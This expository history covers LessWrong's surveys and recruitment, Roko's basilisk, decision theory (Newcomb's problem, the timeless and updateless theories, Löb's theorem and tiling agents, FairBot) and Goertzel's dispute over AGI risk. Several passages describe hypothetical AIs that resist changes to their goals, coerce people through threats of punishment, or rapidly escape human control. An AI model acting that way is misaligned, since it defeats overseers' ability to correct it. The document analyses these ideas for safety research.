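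Warnings alone may also do nothing. The chapter describes a mock legal case in which 57% of people who knew that a flood had happened judged the city negligent. In another group that knew about the flood but had been told to avoid hindsight bias, 56% did. Practice worked better. In another experiment, people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer, but 34% of the answers fell outside. After feedback and an explanation, the figure fell to 19%, still far above the expected 2%.

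### LessWrong and its readers

In early 2009 Yudkowsky moved to a new site, LessWrong, and took his essays with him, while Hanson kept Overcoming Bias as a personal blog. Anyone could register and write on LessWrong, and readers voted posts and comments up or down. The votes a member received added up to a public score called karma. During the first months, members were asked not to discuss AGI or the Singularity, so that Yudkowsky's cause would not dominate the site.

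A member who wrote as Yvain, later known as the blogger Scott Alexander, surveyed the readers. *Survey results* (Yvain, 2009) covers the first survey and *2011 Survey Results* (2011) the second, and a third followed in 2012:

| | 2009 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 166 | 1,090 | 1,195 |
| Men | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| Mean age | 27 | 27 | 28 |
| Mean estimate of the chance of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe that kills over 90% of people | 73% | 68% | 71% |

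In the 2011 LessWrong survey, 86% of respondents were white, 43% were students and about a third were computer scientists. Nearly three-quarters were atheists who did not consider themselves spiritual. Liberals slightly outnumbered libertarians, who had been the largest political group in 2009. Respondents were self-selected, and in 2012 about half were people who read the site but had never posted.

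The 2009 results did not rank the dangers. In the two later surveys, readers chose the disaster they most feared, and in 2012 the question was which one was most likely to kill over 90% of humanity before 2100:

| Disaster | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 17.8% | 23.0% |
| Unfriendly AI | 16.5% | 13.5% |
| Nuclear war | 13.9% | 13.1% |
| Environmental collapse | 13.3% | 14.5% |
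| Economic or political collapse | 12.3% | 11.6% |
| Natural pandemic | 8.2% | 8.4% |
| Nanotechnology | 4.2% | 4.1% |
| Asteroid | 4.2% | 3.6% |

AI came second in the 2011 survey and third in 2012, even though the founder of an AI risk institute had set up the site. One reader called this an embarrassment for the institute, because 38.5% of respondents had read at least three-quarters of the Sequences. But AI may have received fewer votes because of the date in the question. The median guess for the Singularity in 2011 was 2080, and a quarter of those who gave a date put it at 2150 or later. Another reader analysed 822 replies and found that people with closer ties to the site were more likely to choose AI.

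Yvain also tested whether readers' confidence matched their accuracy. In 2011 they guessed when Isaac Newton published his *Principia* and said how sure they were. On average they were 34% confident of being close enough, and 42% of them were. In 2012 the question was the birth year of Thomas Bayes, after whom the site's favourite theorem is named. People who were about 50% confident were right only 17% of the time. Yvain called this "atrocious", and found that about 210 experienced members did no better. A single trivia question is a poor test, since one that misleads most people makes them look overconfident. Still, the surveys offer no good evidence that reading the site had cured overconfidence, the bias that is easiest to measure.

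### Turning readers into researchers

The institute invited promising people to live and work with its staff. Anna Salamon's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* (2009) offered room, board and airfare but no stipend, and asked applicants only for a quick email at first. The programme was still taking applications the following March.

In February 2010 Yudkowsky began publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a free online novel in which a scientist has raised Harry and taught him to test his beliefs. In an early chapter Harry gives Hermione a puzzle from a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. She has to discover the rule that 2, 4, 6 follows by proposing other sets of three numbers. Most people guess something like "add two each time", try only examples that fit, and never find out that any three rising numbers will do. Only 21% of Wason's subjects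 got the rule right.

The novel reached people whom essays had not. In 2011, 18% of survey respondents said it had brought them to LessWrong. In 2012, 22% said so, about as many as had followed Yudkowsky from Overcoming Bias.

In the summer of 2011, the institute began teaching rationality through practice rather than reading, with a one-week "minicamp" and a longer boot camp. In 2012 this work became a separate nonprofit, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), led by Salamon and Julia Galef. CFAR turned findings from psychology into exercises and taught them at workshops. Given the experiments on hindsight and overconfidence, practice was more promising than essays, but a few days of exercises would not necessarily change how someone thought about AI years later.

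The clearest case of successful recruitment is Luke Muehlhauser. In a 2011 survey, more respondents said they had come to LessWrong from his blog, Common Sense Atheism, than from any other blog. He joined the institute as a visiting fellow that year and became its executive director before the year ended. Yudkowsky said in 2011 that the institute had grown faster and attracted "more interesting people" since he began explaining the basics. He was not a neutral judge, and the Summits were also attracting people at the time, so nobody can say how much of the growth the essays caused.

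In the 2012 survey, the 961 people who answered the question about donations reported giving an average of $309 a year to the institute and CFAR, or about $297,000 in all. At least three-quarters of them gave nothing. Only 3.3% of respondents, about 40 people, worked in AI. The essays had attracted far more young programmers and students than AI researchers.

### Insularity and deference

Critics described LessWrong as inward-looking, with its own jargon and settled opinions that sometimes conflicted with mainstream science. The mathematician who interviewed Yudkowsky in 2011 admired his work but regretted that people with different visions of the future did their serious thinking among those who agreed with them. He wrote that each group could see the faults in the others' reasoning but not in its own. Some readers of the site were also critical, including one who, when asked to describe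 it in 2012, wrote "Robot god apocalypse cult spinoff from Harry Potter."

The surveys bear on one part of the charge, that readers took their opinions from Yudkowsky. In 2009, 85 of the 114 people with a view on the Singularity preferred his version to Hanson's. The Sequences also defend the "many worlds" interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome happens in some branch of the universe. In all three surveys, long-standing readers thought this interpretation more likely to be true than newcomers did. The 2012 survey showed no clear connection between belief in it and knowledge of physics. People who could solve the basic equation of quantum mechanics gave many worlds an average probability of 54%, and people who couldn't gave it 51%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

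Readers were more independent on other subjects. Yudkowsky strongly supported cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later. In 2011 the most committed members thought cryonics less likely to work than newcomers did, though more of them had signed up for it. The figures also don't show how much of the agreement with Yudkowsky came from deference, how much from persuasion, and how much from people leaving when they disagreed.

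Defenders could point to the voting system, which rewarded good criticism. In 2012 readers gave GiveWell's long critique of the institute one of the highest scores in the site's history. But voting also let a majority bury what it disliked, and the site depended heavily on a few writers. When Yudkowsky turned mainly to fiction and Alexander started his own blog around 2013, activity declined, and by 2015 it was a fraction of its peak.

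The deletion of a post did the worst damage to LessWrong's reputation. In July 2010 a member called Roko argued that an otherwise benevolent future superintelligence might punish people who had known it could exist and had not helped to create it, because fear of the punishment would make people help sooner. Only those who had heard the argument would be at risk, so it became known as "Roko's basilisk", after the mythical creature that kills with a look. Yudkowsky deleted the post, berated Roko in public and banned the subject for about five years.

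An obvious weakness of the argument is that the AI has no ordinary reason to carry out the threat, because once it exists, punishing people can't make it arrive any earlier. To get around this, Roko relied on unconventional decision theories that members of the site were developing. Yudkowsky later said he had never believed the argument, but had objected to someone publishing an idea that, if it were right, would harm whoever read it. This position is consistent, and Bostrom's work on information hazards gives it some support, but the ban completely failed to keep people from hearing about the basilisk. It also gave outsiders the impression that a community devoted to clear thinking was frightened of a thought experiment. Later accounts treat the stories of panicked readers as exaggerated.

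That same year the Australian novelist Greg Egan satirized the community in *Zendegi*. A character who introduces himself by his IQ promotes a blog called "Overpowering Falsehood", and a "Benign Superintelligence Bootstrap Project" aims to build a machine that will solve everyone's problems. The joke about IQ was close to the truth. The LessWrong surveys asked for IQ scores, and the 2009 respondents who gave one averaged 146, a figure many readers refused to believe. Yudkowsky had answered this kind of satire in his 2008 chapter, where he argued, much as he later did to Horgan, that literary criticism can't be used to estimate the chance of an asteroid strike.

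A 2024 study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues makes a more serious version of the complaint. It treats AI safety as a community in which recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. It examines web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. In such a community, the people who judge an argument have often joined because they found it convincing, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Most of the institutions the study describes date from after 2013, but LessWrong already combined several of their functions. It published the argument about AI, taught readers a way to assess it, and supplied some of the people who then worked on the problem.

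## Decision theory and reflective stability

Most discussion on LessWrong was about how people should reason, but a few members worked on how a machine should reason. They asked which goals, and which way of choosing between actions, an AI would keep if it could rewrite itself. An agent is reflectively stable if it would keep its present goals and way of deciding even when free to change them. Yudkowsky had treated self-modification informally in his 2001 design, and between 2009 and 2013 he and others tried to formulate the question mathematically.

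### Gandhi's pill and the Gödel machine

Omohundro argued that a powerful chess robot would protect its interest in chess. Yudkowsky and colleagues make the same point with Gandhi, who would probably refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people. If most goals survive self-modification in this way, the task is to choose an AI that wants good things from the start. The same reasoning applies to bad goals, so a machine that wants paperclips would refuse a change that made it care about people.

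Gandhi's choice is easier than an AI's because he knows what the pill does. An AI would have to work out the effects of new code, which might produce a mind cleverer than its own. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, had proposed an answer in 2003, which he called the "Gödel machine". One part of the program works on ordinary tasks while another searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the machine's code, hardware, surroundings and goal. The machine may rewrite any of its own code, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that switching now has a higher expected value than keeping the old code and searching further.

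A Gödel machine makes a change only if it can prove that the change is good, so it misses every good change that it can't prove to be good. Yudkowsky later called its rule for making changes "underspecified". The design also assumes a method for calculating the expected value of an action, and philosophers had been arguing about the right method since 1969.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle that started the argument, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it. A superintelligent Predictor offers someone two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000, and box B is opaque. The person may take box B alone or both boxes. The Predictor has already put $1,000,000 in box B if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and has left it empty if it predicted that they would take both. Its past predictions have almost always been right, and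 it is gone by the time the person chooses.

| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory tells people to choose the action they would be happiest to learn they had taken. Causal decision theory tells them to choose the action with the best physical effects. Suppose the Predictor is right 90% of the time. For an evidential agent, taking only box B is strong evidence that the box is full. A causal agent notes that nothing it does now can change the contents, so it uses the same probability for both actions. The table assumes 50%, but any figure gives the same $1,000 advantage to taking both:

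| | Expected value of box B alone | Expected value of both boxes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 | 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000 | Box B |
| Causal | 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000 | 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000 | Both |

Evidential agents do well in this game but badly in others. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) imagines a gene that causes fatal throat abscesses and also makes people like chewing gum. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die, against 99% of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing lowers the death rate in both groups, but most chewers have the gene, so deciding to chew is evidence of having it. An evidential agent therefore avoids the gum and gives up its protection. Some evidential theorists reply that an agent who has noticed its own craving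 already has this evidence, and chewing adds nothing to it. Yudkowsky observes that, according to its supporters, the same defence leads to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

He thought ordinary people would take only box B and also chew the gum, although neither theory recommends both. To check, he gave four friends Newcomb's problem and a puzzle with the same structure as the gum case. Three took only box B, and all four settled on the causal answer to the other puzzle, one after a change of mind. He acknowledged that the sample was small.

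### Why a causal agent would rewrite itself

A causal agent that can edit its own code can do better in Newcomb's problem by committing to a choice before the Predictor examines it. Suppose the agent learns on Monday that the Predictor will examine it on Tuesday and offer it the boxes on Wednesday. On Monday it can still affect the contents of box B. If it adds the line "in Newcomb's problem, take only box B" to its code, the Predictor will read the line and fill the box, and the agent will get $1,000,000. If it leaves its code alone, it will get $1,000, so the edit is worth $999,000 by the agent's own causal standard.

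Yudkowsky called a decision theory "reflectively inconsistent" if an agent using it would wish for a different one. Causal decision theory fails this test whenever an agent expects to meet a good enough predictor. The agent could rewrite its own code, but that would only partly fix the problem. A rewrite on Monday can't affect a prediction made the previous Sunday, so the agent has no causal reason to prepare for that case, and its new rule would depend on the date of the rewrite.

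Defenders of causal decision theory had a reply dating from 1978, when the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued that the Predictor pays people to be irrational, and that this doesn't make irrationality wise. Yudkowsky accepted that some games are unfair in this way. If a superintelligence threatens to kill a woman's daughter unless she picks a box by alphabetical order, without thinking about the consequences, she should wish she were someone who chooses alphabetically, but her wish doesn't discredit thinking about consequences. He argued that Newcomb's problem is different because the Predictor rewards everyone who takes only box B, whatever their reasons, so a causal agent can't blame its smaller winnings on a bias against its way of reasoning.

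This answers the charge of unfairness but doesn't prove that taking one box is rational. A causal decision theorist can agree that it pays to become a one-boxer beforehand and still insist that leaving $1,000 behind is a mistake once the boxes are on the table.

### Timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky wanted a decision procedure that an AI would have no reason to change. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), he summarized his proposal in one sentence, saying that an agent should choose as though it controlled the output of the abstract computation it is running. Two pocket calculators adding the same numbers show the same answer, even on different continents, because they carry out the same calculation. If the Predictor simulates the agent, the agent and the simulation are also two copies of one calculation. A timeless agent chooses the output of that calculation that would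 lead to the best world. If the output is "box B", the simulation gives it too and the box is full, so the agent takes only box B.

In the gum case, the output of the calculation doesn't affect who has the gene, so the agent chews the gum. Yudkowsky drew such problems as causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects, and added a point for the unknown result of a computation. Arrows run from this point to everything that depends on the result, including the actions of other agents who run the same computation.

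The clearest test is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without communicating. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A causal agent defects because doing so earns it one more point whatever the other player does. If it plays against an exact copy of itself, the copy reasons identically and each gets 1 point. A timeless agent playing against its copy knows that their choices will match, compares 2 points with 1, and cooperates. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had argued for this conclusion under the name "superrationality", and Yudkowsky offered his theory as a formal version of it.

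Most opponents are not exact copies of the agent. With these payoffs, the agent gains a point by cooperating if the opponent is running the same computation and loses a point if the opponent decides independently. It should cooperate when it is more than 50% confident that the computations are the same. Yudkowsky allowed for this uncertainty, but he gave no general method for deciding whether two different programs count as the same computation.

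He also did not give the full procedure. In the section on the "timeless decision procedure", he postponed the formal algorithm because it needed extra steps, and he never returned to it in the paper.

### Updateless decision theory and the counterfactual mugging

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime member of the Extropians list, wrote that there was "little hope" of seeing Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory in print soon. In August 2009 he posted his own theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. One reader of the post asked people other than Yudkowsky who used the name "timeless decision theory" what exactly they thought they were talking about.

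Dai's theory can handle a puzzle that the others cannot. Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong member, introduced this puzzle, the "counterfactual mugging", in March 2009, according to *Timeline of decision theory*. A trustworthy predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. The coin has landed heads, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

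Dai wrote the puzzle as a short program in which the agent starts with $100:

| Policy | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Before the toss, any agent that wants money would choose to be one that pays. Once the coin lands heads, causal and evidential agents refuse, because paying can only lose them money. LessWrong's entry on *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that both would have agreed to pay if asked beforehand. A timeless agent also refuses. It understands that Omega's prediction depends on its computation, but it has seen the coin, so it gives no weight to the world in which the coin landed tails. All three would rewrite themselves to pay if they expected to meet Omega.

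An updateless agent pays. It doesn't use what it has seen to rule out possible worlds. It uses it only to look up the right action in a plan that was best at the start. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the rule compactly. Let *f* be a policy that assigns an output to every input the agent might receive. Let *M*(*f*, *E*) be the probability of a history *E* if the agent follows *f*, and let *U*(*E*) be the value of that history. The expected value of the policy is

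*EU*(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*),

where the sum covers all possible histories. The agent finds the policy with the highest total and then, on receiving an input, does what that policy prescribes.

McAllister's formula includes a correction that Dai made in February 2010. Dai's first version chose the best output for one input at a time, which can fail when copies of an agent have to coordinate. For example, two copies might receive the numbers 1 and 2, and win $10 each only if one says "A" and the other "B". A copy that thinks only about its own number has no reason to prefer either letter, but an agent that chooses a whole policy can settle on "A for 1, B for 2".

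Dai showed that an agent that gives up the usual updating on evidence still behaves like a Bayesian when that is the best policy. If an urn holds five red and five white balls, the agent assigns a probability of 5/10 to drawing a red one. After one red ball has come out, it assigns 4/9, because the policy of counting the remaining balls scores best over all the orders in which the balls could be drawn.

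The four procedures give these answers:

| Procedure | Newcomb's problem | Chewing gum | Prisoner's dilemma with a copy | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Both boxes | Chew | Defect | Refuse |
| Evidential | Box B | Don't chew | Cooperate | Refuse |
| Timeless | Box B | Chew | Cooperate | Refuse |
| Updateless | Box B | Chew | Cooperate | Pay |

### The complaint that the theories were underspecified

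Academic decision theorists found these theories underspecified, and both founding texts support this criticism. Dai's agent relies on a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that somehow estimates what would follow from each possible output. The open problems he listed included handling mathematical uncertainty and translating human preferences into preferences about programs.

The gap is hard to fill because an agent's program has only one output for a given input. If that output is "box B", then "the program outputs both boxes" is as false as "2 + 2 = 5", and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. To compare its options, the agent has to work out what the world would be like if a false mathematical statement were true. Yudkowsky recognized this problem and called it "the confusing singularity at the heart of decision theory". He argued that any decision procedure involves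 imagining impossible worlds, and that a timeless agent at least doesn't know in advance which worlds are impossible. But a theory that relies on such worlds needs a rule for describing them, and neither he nor Dai supplied one.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who later ran MIRI, reworked the ideas as "functional decision theory". In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the academic philosopher Schwarz (2018) criticises the theory using a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. A person who sees the million dollars in box B can take both boxes and be certain of $1,000 more. Schwarz regards this as the rational choice, even though people disposed to make it usually find box B empty. Yudkowsky and Soares instead judge a pattern of behaviour by how well people who follow it do.

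The two sides are partly answering different questions. Schwarz assesses a choice by someone whose character is already fixed, whereas a self-modifying AI can also choose its character. Even if Schwarz is right about rationality, an AI that expects to meet predictors has a motive to stop being a causal agent.

### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

An AI with the right decision theory still has to be sure that its next version will use that theory well. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a 2013 post announcing a draft paper by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, explains why testing might not be enough. An AI might rewrite itself a million times. If each rewrite carried an independent one-in-a-million risk of corrupting its goals, the goals would have only a 37% chance of surviving every rewrite. A proof adds no such risk at each step if its axioms are true.

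Proofs run into a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let *T* be a consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and write □*S* for "*T* contains a proof of *S*". Löb's theorem is:

If *T* proves □*S* → *S*, then *T* proves *S*.

The formula □*S* → *S* means "if *S* has a proof, then *S* is true". People who trust *T* believe this about every sentence. The theorem shows that *T* itself can prove this formula only for sentences it can already prove, so *T* can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

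Suppose an AI called Old acts only when it can prove in *T* that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build New, a cleverer AI that follows the same rule and uses the same system.

1. Old reads New's code and proves that New will take an action only if New finds a proof in *T* that the action is safe.
2. Old can't check New's actions one by one, because New will think of things that Old can't. It needs to prove that whatever New does will be safe.
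3. Let *S* be the sentence "action *b* is safe". From step 1, Old knows that if New does *b*, then □*S*. To conclude that *b* is safe, Old also needs □*S* → *S*.
4. By Löb's theorem, *T* proves □*S* → *S* only if it already proves *S*. Old would have to find its own proof that *b* is safe, which is the work it wanted to leave to New.
5. If *T* could prove □*S* → *S* for every action, it would prove that every action is safe, including those it can prove to be disastrous. *T* would then contradict itself.

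Old therefore can't approve New merely because New trusts its own proofs. The same reasoning applies if New is Old the next day, with unchanged code.

An AI can approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system than its own. Let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus the axiom that *T*₀'s proofs are reliable, let *T*₂ add the same axiom about *T*₁, and so on. An AI that uses *T*₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses *T*₉₉, which can approve one that uses *T*₉₈. After a hundred rewrites, the AI is down to *T*₀ and can't approve another. This approach is unsatisfactory because the AI loses some of its mathematics each time it improves itself.

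A reader of *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a less technical guide to the tiling agents paper, suggested forbidding each AI to build a successor that lacked the same restrictions. The reader acknowledged that the AIs could then never improve their basic logic. The rule would come from the programmers rather than from the AI's own judgement that its successor is safe. Lenat had protected part of Eurisko's code in a similar way.

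### The November 2012 workshop and the papers that followed

The Singularity Institute held its first research workshop in November 2012, while preparing to focus on mathematics. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff worked there with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano on ways around the obstacle, and refined the results at a second workshop in April 2013.

In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, "tiling" agents approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, which approve others in turn, so the pattern repeats like identical tiles on a floor. The paper describes technical ways to keep the pattern going. One uses an endless descending sequence of systems, each able to trust the next, so the AI never reaches the bottom. Another leaves the number of remaining levels unspecified, which lets an AI and its successor run the same code. According to the announcement, these methods only partially address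 the underlying puzzle. They work best in a world without chance. New information can lower a probability but doesn't invalidate a proof, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had no satisfactory rule for agents that reason with probabilities.

The same four people took a different approach to the problem in another 2013 paper, "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic". The logician Alfred Tarski had proved that a consistent formal language rich enough for arithmetic can't define its own notion of truth, because it could then express a sentence meaning "this sentence is false". The four asked whether a system could instead describe its own probabilities. They proposed that if the system gives a sentence a probability strictly between *a* and *b*, it should be certain that the probability lies in that range.

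If the system gave the sentence "my probability is below 50%" a probability of 30%, the system would be certain that the sentence was true and should have given it 100%. If the system gave it 70%, the system would be certain that the sentence was false and should have given it 0%. The only consistent value is exactly 50%. The system can know this value to any number of decimal places, but it can't be certain that the value is exactly 50%, and that small uncertainty avoids the paradox. Christiano and the others proved that some assignment of probabilities satisfies the rule for all sentences at once, but their proof does not provide a way to calculate it.

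### Programs that read each other's code

Löb's theorem makes it hard for an AI to trust its successor, but it can help two AIs trust each other. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied programs that play the game after reading each other's source code. Researchers in the 1980s had already described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. This program is safe but fragile, because two versions that differ by a single character will defect against each other. Simulating the opponent also fails when both programs do it, because each simulates the other simulating it, without end.

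FairBot instead looks for a proof in ordinary arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When FairBot plays FairBot, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Let *C* be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".

1. FairBot's code makes it cooperate if it finds a proof that its opponent does. Here the opponent is also FairBot, so if there is a proof of *C*, then *C* is true.
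2. Anyone can verify step 1 by reading the code, so arithmetic proves □*C* → *C*.
3. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves *C*.
4. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

Vladimir Slepnev, a LessWrong member, was the first to prove that two FairBots cooperate with each other. The programs don't have to be identical, or even written in the same programming language. Let *A* and *B* mean that the first and second programs cooperate. Each program cooperates if it is provable that the other does, so □*A* → *B* and □*B* → *A*, where □ means "it is provable that". If there is a proof of "*A* and *B*", there are proofs of both parts, so both programs cooperate. Löb's theorem then gives "*A* and *B*". If arithmetic is sound, no opponent can get FairBot to cooperate and then defect against it.

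FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everybody, so it gets 2 points when it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to collect the extra point. It cooperates only if it also finds a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against the unconditional cooperator. They also looked for a best possible program of this type and found several obstacles to defining one.

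These programs replace the timeless agent's vague "same computation" with something that can be proved, but only when the players can read each other's code and have plenty of time to search for a proof. A commenter on Dai's 2009 post raised a case they don't cover, in which two people each design an AI and the AIs play a single prisoner's dilemma with their code hidden. The commenter asked whether designers who would defect in such a game themselves should build AIs that defect, and remained confused about the answer.

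### Provers and learning systems

The 2013 announcement drew a mixed response. One reader was impressed, having thought a year earlier that the organization was spending its money on Harry Potter fan fiction. Another doubted that the work would ever apply to a real AI. This reader argued that there might be ten billion equally plausible models of a future AI, so research on one of them was unlikely to be relevant. A self-improving AI might resemble the Chinese economy, or a chess program that adjusts its weights according to which ones win games, at least as much as it resembled a theorem prover. The reader thought it more useful to wait until people knew what AGI would look like.

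Yudkowsky replied that a first formal model is useful even if it is wrong, because it lets people state exactly what it can't do. He compared the work to describing a perfect chess player with unlimited computing power. Such a description is far from Deep Blue, but someone who couldn't give one would not understand chess well enough to build Deep Blue. According to the announcement itself, the paper is "very far off from how a realistic AI would work".

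The sceptical reader in this exchange better predicted which machines would come next. Developers now make neural networks by adjusting billions of numbers until the network performs well, and nobody proves that a new version is safe before switching to it. The Löbian obstacle doesn't stop these systems because they don't require proof. But Yudkowsky's question still applies, because an AI that helps to train its successor needs some reason to expect that the successor will share its goals.

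Researchers have since filled some of the gaps. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and others at MIRI published "Logical Induction", which describes an algorithm that gives steadily better probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. The algorithm supplies part of what Dai had called mathematical intuition but is far too slow for practical use. The same year Andrew Critch published a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited memory and time, so FairBot no longer needs unlimited resources. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) deals with a program that avoids endless simulation by cooperating with a small probability and otherwise copying its simulated opponent. This program and FairBot cooperate with each other, although they work on different principles. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) still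 uses the FairBot derivation as its example of cooperation between programs.

Progress on impossible worlds has been slower. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) endorsed Dai's move from choosing actions to choosing policies, but left reasoning about false mathematics for future research. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveyed the remaining obstacles for agents that are part of the world they act on, including the need to reason about themselves.

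The tiling problem has a partial answer for agents that use probabilities. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to them, but he didn't show that they would approve successors like themselves. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which updateless agents would approve such successors. In the basic case, an agent gains nothing by rewriting itself if its initial beliefs are coherent and it already knows all their logical consequences, though no real machine can know them all.

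## The dispute with builders of general AI, and the founding of DeepMind

The reader who told Yudkowsky in 2013 to wait until people knew what an AGI would look like was repeating an objection that AGI researchers had made for years. The few people openly trying to build general AI in the 2000s used the same mailing lists and spoke at the same conferences as the people who feared it. Ben Goertzel, Bill Hibbard and Shane Legg agreed with Yudkowsky that AGI was possible and could be dangerous, but they doubted that anyone could work out how to make it safe before learning how to build it. In 2010 Legg co-founded DeepMind, a London company that set out to build AGI, and Yudkowsky introduced its founders to their first major investor.

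### Goertzel's post at the institute

In 2008 the Singularity Institute and Goertzel's company Novamente provided seed money for OpenCog, an open-source AGI project that started from Novamente's software. Yudkowsky had given up this kind of work. Goertzel was the institute's director of research at the time. The usual date for his appointment is 2007, but he connects the title with the OpenCog funding in an October 2010 essay on the website of IEET, a transhumanist think tank.

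Goertzel recalled that OpenCog was the only research he directed at the institute. Other people ran the rest, and occasional talk of working together more closely came to nothing. The institute's support shrank after Michael Vassar replaced Tyler Emerson as leader, and the institute later decided that OpenCog was outside its focus. Goertzel then gave up the title but stayed on as an adviser, and he described the arrangement as normal for a small organization.

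Builders of general AI had few other sources of money. In a later statement, *Goertzel vs Epstein*, Goertzel says he approached hundreds of possible funders over the decades. One of them, the financier Jeffrey Epstein, gave Goertzel's projects about $360,000 over some seventeen years, including $2,000 to the Singularity Institute in 2009 for a videographer. Epstein had already gone to jail by then. Goertzel says he accepted Epstein's account of the case without checking it, and regrets taking the money.

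### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel wrote his 2010 essay after readers influenced by the institute filled the comments on a blog post about OpenCog, his AGI project. Several hoped the project would fail so that it would not kill everyone. One wrote that anyone who went ahead without being 100% sure of an AGI's safety was "committing the Holocaust".

He called the belief behind these comments the institute's "Scary Idea". It holds that developing advanced AGI without a design that is provably safe, or something close to that, is highly likely to end the human race against its will. Goertzel accepted that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, and objected to "highly likely". He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and found no clear argument for this claim, so he put one together himself from four premises:

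| Premise | Goertzel's view |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans. | Plausible, though great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings. |
| Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would probably soon lose its respect for them. | Doubtful. Human values have changed throughout history and already take many forms, so they are fairly robust. |
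| Once an AGI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself very fast, and people will have little hope of stopping it. | Possible, but very unlikely before an AGI has obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and progress to that level will be somewhat gradual. |
| Unless the AGI was provably Friendly at the start, its rapid rise will very probably produce a machine that does not respect humans' right to exist. | Unknown. The odds depend on features of AGI that researchers will discover by experimenting with early systems. |

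Nobody builds an AI by picking a mind at random, so the first premise matters only if the builders' choices do little to narrow the range of possible minds. The changes in values that Goertzel mentions in his reply to the second premise all took place in human brains, so they provide little evidence of how a machine with an approximate copy of those values would behave.

Goertzel's strongest point is that showing a disaster is possible does not show it is likely. But someone can reject the Scary Idea and still see great danger. A person who gives a rapid rise a 30% chance, and a fatal outcome after one a 50% chance, puts the probability of extinction this way at 15%, which is well short of "highly likely". Goertzel declined to estimate either figure. He argued that delay was harmful too, because people die every day of diseases that AGI might cure, and because unaided humans might not survive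 the other technologies they were developing. He worried more about malicious people misusing early AGIs than about a sudden rise to superintelligence. He suggested the slogan "You don't have to kill my grandma to avoid the Holocaust!"

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe, for three reasons:

- **Physics.** A proof applies to a mathematical model of a computer. Real computers obey the laws of physics, which scientists revise from time to time, and a revision could make the proof irrelevant.
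- **The goal.** Nobody knows how to turn "safety" or "Friendliness" into a precise mathematical goal. People understand values mostly through experience and empathy, so Goertzel thought an AGI would learn them best by living among people, which is hard to formalize. He considered coherent extrapolated volition "incredibly infeasible".
- **Computing power.** He suspected that any system with high general intelligence and realistic hardware would be partly unpredictable. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power to build.

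He proposed to build simple AGIs first, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers, and to study their ethics as well as their abilities. Researchers would develop a theory from the results, and humanity would then decide whether to go on to superintelligence, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technologies.

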